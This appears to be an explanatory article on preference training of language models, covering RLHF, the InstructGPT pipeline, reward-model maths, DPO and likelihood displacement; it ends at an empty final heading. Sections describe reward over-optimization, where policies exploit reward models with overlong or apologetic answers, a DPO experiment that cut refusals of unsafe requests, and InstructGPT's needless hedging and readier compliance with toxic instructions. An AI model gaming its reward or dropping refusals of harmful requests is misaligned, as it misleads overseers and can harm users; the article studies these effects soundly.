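# How preference training shapes a language model's defaults, refusals and conversation: RLHF and DPO after pretraining

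## From a text predictor to an assistant

Preference training is a stage in building chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better, then use them to train a language model to give the better kind of answer more often. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). RLHF uses the judgements to train a separate reward model that scores answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally PPO, then trains the chatbot to give answers that score higher. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the judgements. Both methods are part of post-training, which is all the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

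Nathan Lambert, who has trained several open language models, traces training on human feedback to 2008, when people scored a software agent's actions to teach it what they wanted. According to his *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), researchers used human comparisons to train agents on Atari games in 2017 and language models in 2019. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made the technique famous.

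### A model that continues text

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, a language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a passage, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives the probability of a whole passage as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "George" has a probability of 0.6 after some prompt, and "W." has a probability of 0.5 after that prompt and "George", the two together have a probability of 0.3.

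Pretraining sets these probabilities. Developers run the model over web pages, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens in total by Lambert's estimate. They keep adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. A model that has had only this training is a base model.

Nothing in pretraining refers to a user or a request. In *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on post-training, Liu describes this as a mismatch of objectives. A pretrained model may have a latent ability to follow instructions, refuse when appropriate and keep to a style, but pretraining does not select for these behaviors.

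Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how a base model and a post-trained version of it respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and moves on to John McCain. It then produces what look like scraps of web pages, including an executive order dated September 1, a deadline under an internet gambling law, a search phrase about a treaty on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, replies in two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his two terms.

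Both models put the right name first, so the base model did not lack the fact. The models differ in how they treat the prompt. On the web, a sentence like that usually sits inside a longer page, so continuing the page is a reasonable prediction. After post-training, the model treats the same words as a question, answers it and stops. The contrast is milder in some newer base models, which Lambert describes as more flexible, because developers now improve the mix of pretraining text and add curated material towards the end of pretraining.

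### Example answers and comparisons

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but each training text is now a request followed by a good reply. One of Lambert's examples pairs a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish with a three-line poem.

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which here means a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Training changes those probabilities. For example, when asked for a goldfish poem, a policy might produce rhyming verse 70% of the time, free verse 29% of the time and a refusal 1% of the time.

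Liu points out that example answers are expensive to collect and that the people who write them do not always write well. SFT also pushes the model towards the exact tokens of the example, even when the task is to write a poem, which has no single correct version. It penalises a harmless synonym in much the same way as a serious mistake.

Lambert's central reason for collecting comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both humans and AI models. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert illustrates this with two more goldfish poems, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. Most people can say which poem they like better, but far fewer could write either.

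The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert's talk gives an example with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old." One answer says that the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969". The other says that people built a special rocket, and that two astronauts walked around on the moon and came home safely. Anyone thinking of the child will choose the second answer. The rater who makes this choice can be a person or an AI model. For example, a developer might give a chatbot both answers and ask which suits a six-year-old.

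Raters compare answers rather than giving each a mark out of ten. According to Liu, such marks are noisy because they vary between raters, between prompts and from day to day. Some interfaces also let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert describes one from Anthropic's early work on Claude that used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Before training the reward model, developers reduced these ratings to a simple choice of one answer over the other.

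That one bit leaves out a good deal. "Chosen" means only better than the alternative, and Lambert notes that both answers in a pair may be wrong. The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice, so a rater who picked the rocket for its short words leaves the same record as one who liked its happy ending. And the two answers may hardly differ. Lambert prints a pair that ChatGPT once offered for comparison in which the contents are nearly the same, so any choice between them must rest on something slight. This is one way a model can pick up unintended habits from the labels, such as long answers, heavy formatting or flattery.

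To train a model on comparisons with reinforcement learning, developers need a reward, a number that measures how good an answer is. A reward model might give the rocket answer 2.0 and the Apollo answer 0.5. A rollout is an answer sampled from a model for training or testing, so running the moon prompt eight times yields eight rollouts. Developers score the rollouts and adjust the weights to make the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. SFT raises the probability of particular tokens that someone else supplied, whereas RLHF, as Lambert explains, works on whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

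The reward only approximates what people want, so a policy trained only to maximize it will find answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model and usually taken after SFT, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from it. The penalty is based on the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero when they give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. Suppose the reference model refuses a borderline request 50% of the time and otherwise answers it. If the policy comes to refuse it 90% of the time, the KL divergence on that prompt is about 0.37; at 99%, it is about 0.64. A weight, written β, sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The penalty also tends to preserve the policy's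 original habits wherever the alternatives earn no more reward.

The usual order is pretraining, SFT and preference training. Many developers add a "mid-training" stage before SFT, which uses a smaller amount of selected text. Since late 2024, many have also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code, so no reward model is needed. Lambert divides the work roughly as follows: SFT teaches the question-and-answer format, preference training shapes style and instils preferences that are hard to put into words, and RLVR improves results on tasks with checkable answers. The datasets for SFT and preference training have grown quickly. By Lambert's round figures, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 example answers and 100,000 comparisons in 2022, while Tülu 3 used about a million of each two years later.

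### Defaults, safety parameters and expressed values

People credit preference data with shaping a model's "behaviour", a word that covers at least three things worth keeping apart.

A default is what a model does when neither the user nor the application's developer has asked for anything else. Asked how to sleep better, an early chatbot might offer one sentence of advice, while a recent one produces headings and a numbered list. The user can override that format by asking for one sentence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes defaults as "overridable starting points" and contrasts them with hard rules that no user or developer can switch off. Some defaults are meant to be easier to override than others. A model may adapt its tone to cues in the conversation, but it should change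 how truthful or objective it is only when explicitly instructed.

A model's actual defaults are how it behaves after training, which can differ from these intended ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not fully match the document. One reason it gives is that training can inadvertently teach behaviour the document rules out.

Safety parameters are a model's learned boundaries between what it refuses, hedges, answers in part and answers in full. If a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, one model might give the figure, another might give it with a warning and a helpline number, and a third might decline to answer.

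The term can mislead, because engineers also call a network's weights its parameters. No single weight holds a threshold for medical questions, and developers have no list of settings where they could look one up. OpenAI has written that its models' behaviours are learned from data, "not programmed explicitly", and that the process resembles training a dog more than ordinary programming. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses the word "grown". A model's caution is a tendency spread over the same billions of weights that encode its knowledge of grammar and geography. The straightforward way to find its limits is to send it a set of requests, sample many responses to each and count the refusals. The resulting rate applies to those requests as worded, and different wording may give a different rate. In a finished product, as OpenAI notes, monitoring and policy enforcement also sit around the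 model, so a refusal in the ChatGPT app may not come from the weights.

Expressed values are the positions and priorities that appear in a model's answers to questions on which people disagree. When asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre, a model may support the ban, oppose it or stay neutral, and that position is called the answer's stance. The word "expressed" limits the term to what is in the text and leaves open whether anything inside the network deserves to be called a value.

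At this stage, it matters who the raters are. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that training aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of the labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, with some influence from customers. It adds that a model trained to follow instructions in English is biased towards the cultural values of English speakers. This is a plausible inference from how OpenAI made the model, but it does not measure how far the labels moved any particular opinion.

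A single preference label can affect a model's defaults, safety parameters and expressed values at once. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, and the faulty one begins with ethical questions for the founder. If these answers formed a preference pair with the plan as the chosen one, a model trained on it might learn to start with the task, which is a default. It might become less cautious about legal but harmful trades, or come to treat the ethics of a business as the owner's own affair. The pair is consistent with all of these lessons, so only tests on other prompts would show which of them the model had learned.

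### What each stage adds and what it inherits

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If this "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment. OpenAI had made a similar claim about InstructGPT a year earlier, saying that its training "unlocks" abilities the base model already had and uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

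Lambert accepts part of this. Under what he calls the elicitation theory, post-training draws out potential that a model gained in pretraining, and it can draw out a great deal. When the Allen Institute for AI revised only the post-training of OLMoE, a small open model, the model's average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48. But Lambert rejects the word "superficial". Reinforcement learning on maths problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on many other tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. Post-training's share of compute is also rising. It was about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model of early 2025, and Lambert expects the elicitation theory to hold mainly for lighter post-training.

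That dispute is mostly about ability, where "unlocking" has a fairly clear meaning, that the base model could already solve the problem given the right prompt. The term is less clear for manners and opinions. Pretraining text contains curt and effusive answers, reckless and timid advice, and every side of most political arguments, and a base model can continue any of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on this variety in *The Persona Selection Model*, proposing that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant.

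If preference training works partly by selecting a character the model learned in pretraining, that character may bring traits that no rater judged. If preference training instead builds behaviour piece by piece, a model's habits should follow its preference labels closely and depend little on its pretraining text. Both accounts can be true of different behaviours, such as refusals and political stances. Researchers can tell them apart by training the same base model on different labels, or by applying the same labels to base models with different pretraining text.

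## InstructGPT and the three-stage RLHF pipeline

InstructGPT is a set of models that OpenAI post-trained from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages: SFT on example answers, a reward model trained on comparisons, and reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. The method began with simulated robots and Atari games, for which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted a reward to people's choices between short video clips. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and labellers preferred the results to the posters' own summaries.

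### The labellers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers checked the flags and rankings against their own and graded the replies. They looked for about 75% agreement and a grade of six out of seven, though they made the final choice subjectively.

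Only 19 labellers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

The researchers asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. They had labellers put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In the evaluation guidelines, they told labellers to decide borderline cases by considering which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The researchers also settled questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

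| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people could try OpenAI's models. More than 96% of the data was in English, and nearly half of the customer prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Ouyang and colleagues report about ten times as many pairs as prompts, which puts the total number of pairs well over Lambert's round figure of 100,000.

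Two InstructGPT labellers agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from chance. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, a narrower task with criteria they had written, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so it is rarely possible to tell from the data which labels another labeller would have disputed.

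### Turning choices into scores

The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The researchers replaced its last layer so that it took a prompt and an answer and output one number instead of probabilities for the next token. They also tried a 175-billion-parameter version, but its training was less stable.

To fit such a model, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

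P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

r(A) is the reward for answer A, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If the rocket answer about the moon landing has a reward of 2.0 and the Apollo answer 0.5, the gap is 1.5, which gives an 82% chance that a rater picks the rocket answer.

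Training then minimizes this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss on that pair is 0.20 if the rater picked the rocket and 1.70 if the rater picked Apollo. Each update raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the push is largest for the pairs the model got most wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. The researchers fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

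When raters disagree about two answers, the reward model learns a smaller gap between the answers' scores. If three quarters of raters choose A over B, the loss is lowest when A's score is log 3, or about 1.1, above B's. The gap would be the same if every rater chose A three times in four, or if three quarters of them always chose A and the rest always chose B. Because the model gives each answer only one score, it can't represent groups of raters with different preferences.

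Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at the same time. To test whether the reward model could predict the choices of new people, they split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. Two labellers agree with each other at a similar rate.

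### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The third stage uses no new labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

InstructGPT set the coefficient of the KL penalty, β, to 0.02. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

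The algorithm was PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Each round of InstructGPT's training had four steps:

1. The policy writes an answer to each of 512 customer prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The program also subtracts a small charge for every token to which the policy gives a higher probability than the SFT model does, and adds a credit where the probability is lower. Over many answers, these amounts average out to the KL penalty.
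3. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the answer. The difference between the outcome and this estimate is the advantage. If the value function expected 0.7 and the answer earned 1.2, the advantage is 0.5.
4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable. It then discards the answers and samples new ones.

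PPO adds a limit to the fourth step. The program compares each token's new probability with the one it had when the policy wrote the answer. With InstructGPT's settings, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, and neither does cutting a bad token's by more than 20%. For a good token that started at 10%, the gain stops at 12% in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues got an average score of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

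The limit applies to each round separately, so small changes can add up over many rounds. InstructGPT trained for 500 rounds, covering 256,000 answers. The KL penalty restrains the total change because it always measures distance from the SFT model.

### How a mild preference becomes a default

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. The objective is

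Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Because r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression under the fraction line is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to one. Let Z be their total over all possible answers, and let q(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which does add up to one. The objective then becomes

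β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ q)

The policy has no influence on the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is q itself:

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, and the reward is evidence that updates it. Developers use PPO to approximate the formula because computing it directly would require Z, a sum over every possible answer. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearrange the same formula to train a policy without a reward model.

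InstructGPT had a habit of hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result and listed factors such as the density of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it did this partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility (openness about uncertainty).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SFT model says the pumpkin will burst 90% of the time and hedges the other 10%. The plain answer has a reward of 0 and the hedge a reward of 1, so by the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would prefer the hedge 73% of the time. At β = 0.5, the hedge's weight is 0.1 × exp(1/0.5), or 0.74, against 0.9 for the plain answer, and its probability rises to 45%. At β = 0.2, its weight is 0.1 × exp(1/0.2), or 14.8, and its probability rises to 94%. Users would then see the plain answer only about 6% of the time,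 even though raters would prefer it 27% of the time.

The formula reproduces the raters' split only when β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. A smaller β exaggerates the majority's choice. A reward gap of 0.1 means that raters prefer the hedge 52.5% of the time, but at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that gap would raise the hedge's probability from 10% to 94%. These figures describe the optimum, which a run of 500 rounds may never reach, but they indicate how strongly training can favor the majority's choice.

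Because the formula multiplies the reference probabilities, the earlier stages still have some influence. If the SFT model would never give an answer, that answer's probability stays at zero whatever its reward. PPO can also reinforce only the answers that the policy samples, and a one-in-a-million answer would probably not appear among 256,000 samples. Without the penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Everyone who asked for a goldfish poem would get the same one, even if the reward model were perfect.

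### What changed in the model

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when the researchers put examples of good answers in GPT-3's prompt. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The smaller model had almost certainly absorbed fewer facts, so its advantage lay in doing what the prompt asked. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

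Some of InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions carried over to areas with few labels. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT had evidently learned more from its mostly English training data than how to handle particular English requests. The results were inconsistent, though, and it often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

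On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that request the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.40 on an automatic toxicity scale, against 0.29 for GPT-3. The model had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones, which is consistent with how its training data was made, since labellers were told to put helpfulness before harmlessness.

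The training also weakened some abilities. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, passages that require reasoning with numbers | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
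| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible next event | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". Reinforcement learning seems to cause most of the loss in translation, but most of the loss on DROP already appears in the model trained only with SFT. The researchers recovered much of the lost performance by mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the PPO stage (last column), and they usually mean this version by "InstructGPT". Labellers liked it about as much as the plain PPO model.

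Increasing β did not have the same effect. In tests on the smallest model, even β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, did not restore the benchmark scores, and the reward fell sharply. Labellers' ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

### When scores rise and answers get worse

Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains increasingly hard against an imperfect reward model. They trained several summarizers with different values of β and asked labellers to compare the outputs with human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, by a growing margin, and eventually their preference for the summaries fell as the predicted preference rose. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

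Mapping the whole curve with people would have been expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in their place. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge and had it label 100,000 pairs. On these labels they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained a policy against each one. The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score roughly followed

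R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. (Gao and colleagues write the second as β, but it is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy did not over-optimize more than a smaller one.

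The decline probably begins when the policy starts writing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were almost always better in that data, the reward model could learn to reward length itself. The policy would then write answers far longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer improved them. Gao and colleagues had seen policies trained like InstructGPT write at great length when a short answer would have been better.

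They also found that the KL penalty made training settle nearer the starting point, much as stopping early would have done, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Because the gold judge is itself a reward model, their method also cannot detect cases in which labellers chose an answer that only looked good.

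*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern for DPO and its relatives, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Gao's formula fit those results well, but a simple quadratic in d fit them about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, the decline can begin before such methods have finished one pass through the data. The survey also covers reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They judge held-out answers better than models that score directly, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set therefore only weakly predicts how well it will hold up in training.

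The learned shortcut can be quite specific. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score answers containing apologies highly. One remedy is to keep the reward model up to date with the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this by repeatedly correcting the reward model for the policy's current answers, and reached a higher final reward without new labels. Another common approach, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) discusses, is to train several reward models and use them to estimate how uncertain a score is. It is still unclear how many comparisons a developer needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for its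 effect.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its labellers and researchers rather than any broader notion of human values. This is a narrower claim than the common one that RLHF teaches a model "human preferences".

The researchers also shaped the preferences used in training. They selected contractors partly for agreeing with their own rankings, wrote the instructions and ruled on edge cases. They also decided to put helpfulness first during training, and the same 40 contractors would presumably have made different choices under the priorities the researchers later used for evaluation. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and the first names on the waiting list for access came from OpenAI's employees. The labellers had to guess from the text of each prompt alone what the customer wanted.

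The second group of labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. This is the best evidence that the result extends beyond the original team, and it rules out a model tuned to the quirks of 40 individuals. But the new labellers came from the same two vendors, and the comparison was easy. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, and people who disagree about politics or religion can still agree that someone who asks for a story should get a story rather than a list of more requests. Only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgement, and 7.7% asked for opinionated content. The high win rates are therefore good evidence that InstructGPT follows instructions better than GPT-3, but weak evidence about contested values.

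Labels on such questions may also be less reliable than they seem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people asked for a judgement often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from cues in the question. They examined two other RLHF datasets, in which raters judged how harmful answers were. When they removed the raters who answered most inconsistently, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has run that check on InstructGPT's labels, and it would reveal little because most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor and so have no majority verdict.

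Even when every label is sincere, fitting one score to all of them favours the larger group when labellers disagree, and a small β then strengthens that effect. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that developers may want to give more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group, but InstructGPT's loss gave every labeller's choice the same weight.

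## Direct preference optimization and the open Olmo 3 recipe

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used four networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. The policy also generated new answers in every round. DPO uses only the policy and the reference model, and it trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs, much as SFT trains on a fixed dataset of example answers.

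DPO made preference training much easier to try. When Rafailov and colleagues published it in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most open models that people called "aligned" had only had SFT. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that researchers took until the autumn to find data and settings that worked for it. The open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then led to much more open research on post-training.

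### From the optimum to a loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z. RLHF begins with a reward and looks for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues solve the same formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

and rearranging gives

r(y) = β·log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β·log Z

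Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and the formula gives that reward. The more probable the policy makes an answer relative to the reference model, the higher the answer's implied reward.

The obstacle is Z, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so β·log Z appears in both rewards and cancels. Training the policy to predict the raters' choices then means minimizing

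loss = −log σ(β·log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β·log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

This is the reward model's loss from InstructGPT, with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores. The difference inside σ is the margin. Computing it requires four numbers for each pair: the log-probability of each answer under each of the two models.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping Z loses no information that matters here. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices between answers and have the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, any Bradley-Terry reward has an equivalent of the form β·log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

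Each training step changes the policy's weights in the direction

β·w·(∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)), where w = σ(−margin)

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, so the step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor w is the probability the policy currently assigns to the wrong choice, so the pairs ranked most wrongly get the largest push, as in reward-model training. When Rafailov and colleagues left out w, the model could degenerate.

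### A worked example

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first the margin is 0, w is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 3. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is about 0.47. The chosen answer is now about seven times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. Yet a margin of 0.5 corresponds to a prediction that only 62% of raters would prefer the chosen answer.

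With a small β, the policy must change a lot to express a mild preference. At β = 0.1, matching a three-to-one split among raters means shifting the odds between the two answers by a factor of 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. DPO exaggerates the majority's choice just as the RLHF optimum does, because it aims at that optimum.

Most datasets also have just one label for each pair, so they don't record a three-to-one split. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling however large the margin grows, so developers using ordinary DPO rely on stopping training early to limit the margin. A variant called identity preference optimization (IPO) instead trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two log-ratios. The target gap is 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1, the same gap as in the example above.

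### When both answers become less likely

Suppose instead that the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 7. The margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 7), which is again 0.5, so the loss is again 0.47. The loss is the same as in the first case even though the model has become about seven times less likely to give the answer that the rater chose. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, some other answers must have become more likely, but the pair contains no information about which ones should.

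Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They reproduced it using one-token replies to a prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred reply, then ran DPO on a single prompt. With "No" as the preferred reply and "Never" as the rejected one, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. The probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

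The cause is how a language model computes token probabilities. It has a vector for each token, and a token becomes more probable when its vector lines up better with the model's internal summary of the text so far. DPO pushes that summary in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, presumably including the negation. The remainder may line up better with "Yes" than with "No".

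For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with their CHES score. They add up the internal vectors the model produces for each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset. The higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of its chosen answers fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the drop.

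Displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as better than non-refusals. When both answers were of the same kind, they used a reward model to rank them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. In Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness doesn't explain the drop.

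Because the models were already fairly cautious, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on these pairs made refusals in general less likely, as in the experiment with "No" and "Never". When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, refusals increased. Adding an SFT term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.

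Displacement is often harmless, because the probability may move to answers that are just as good. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is usually what happens in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record. With safety data, displacement means that a developer can't work out the effect on refusals by counting how many chosen answers are refusals, because the rejected answers matter as much.

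### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

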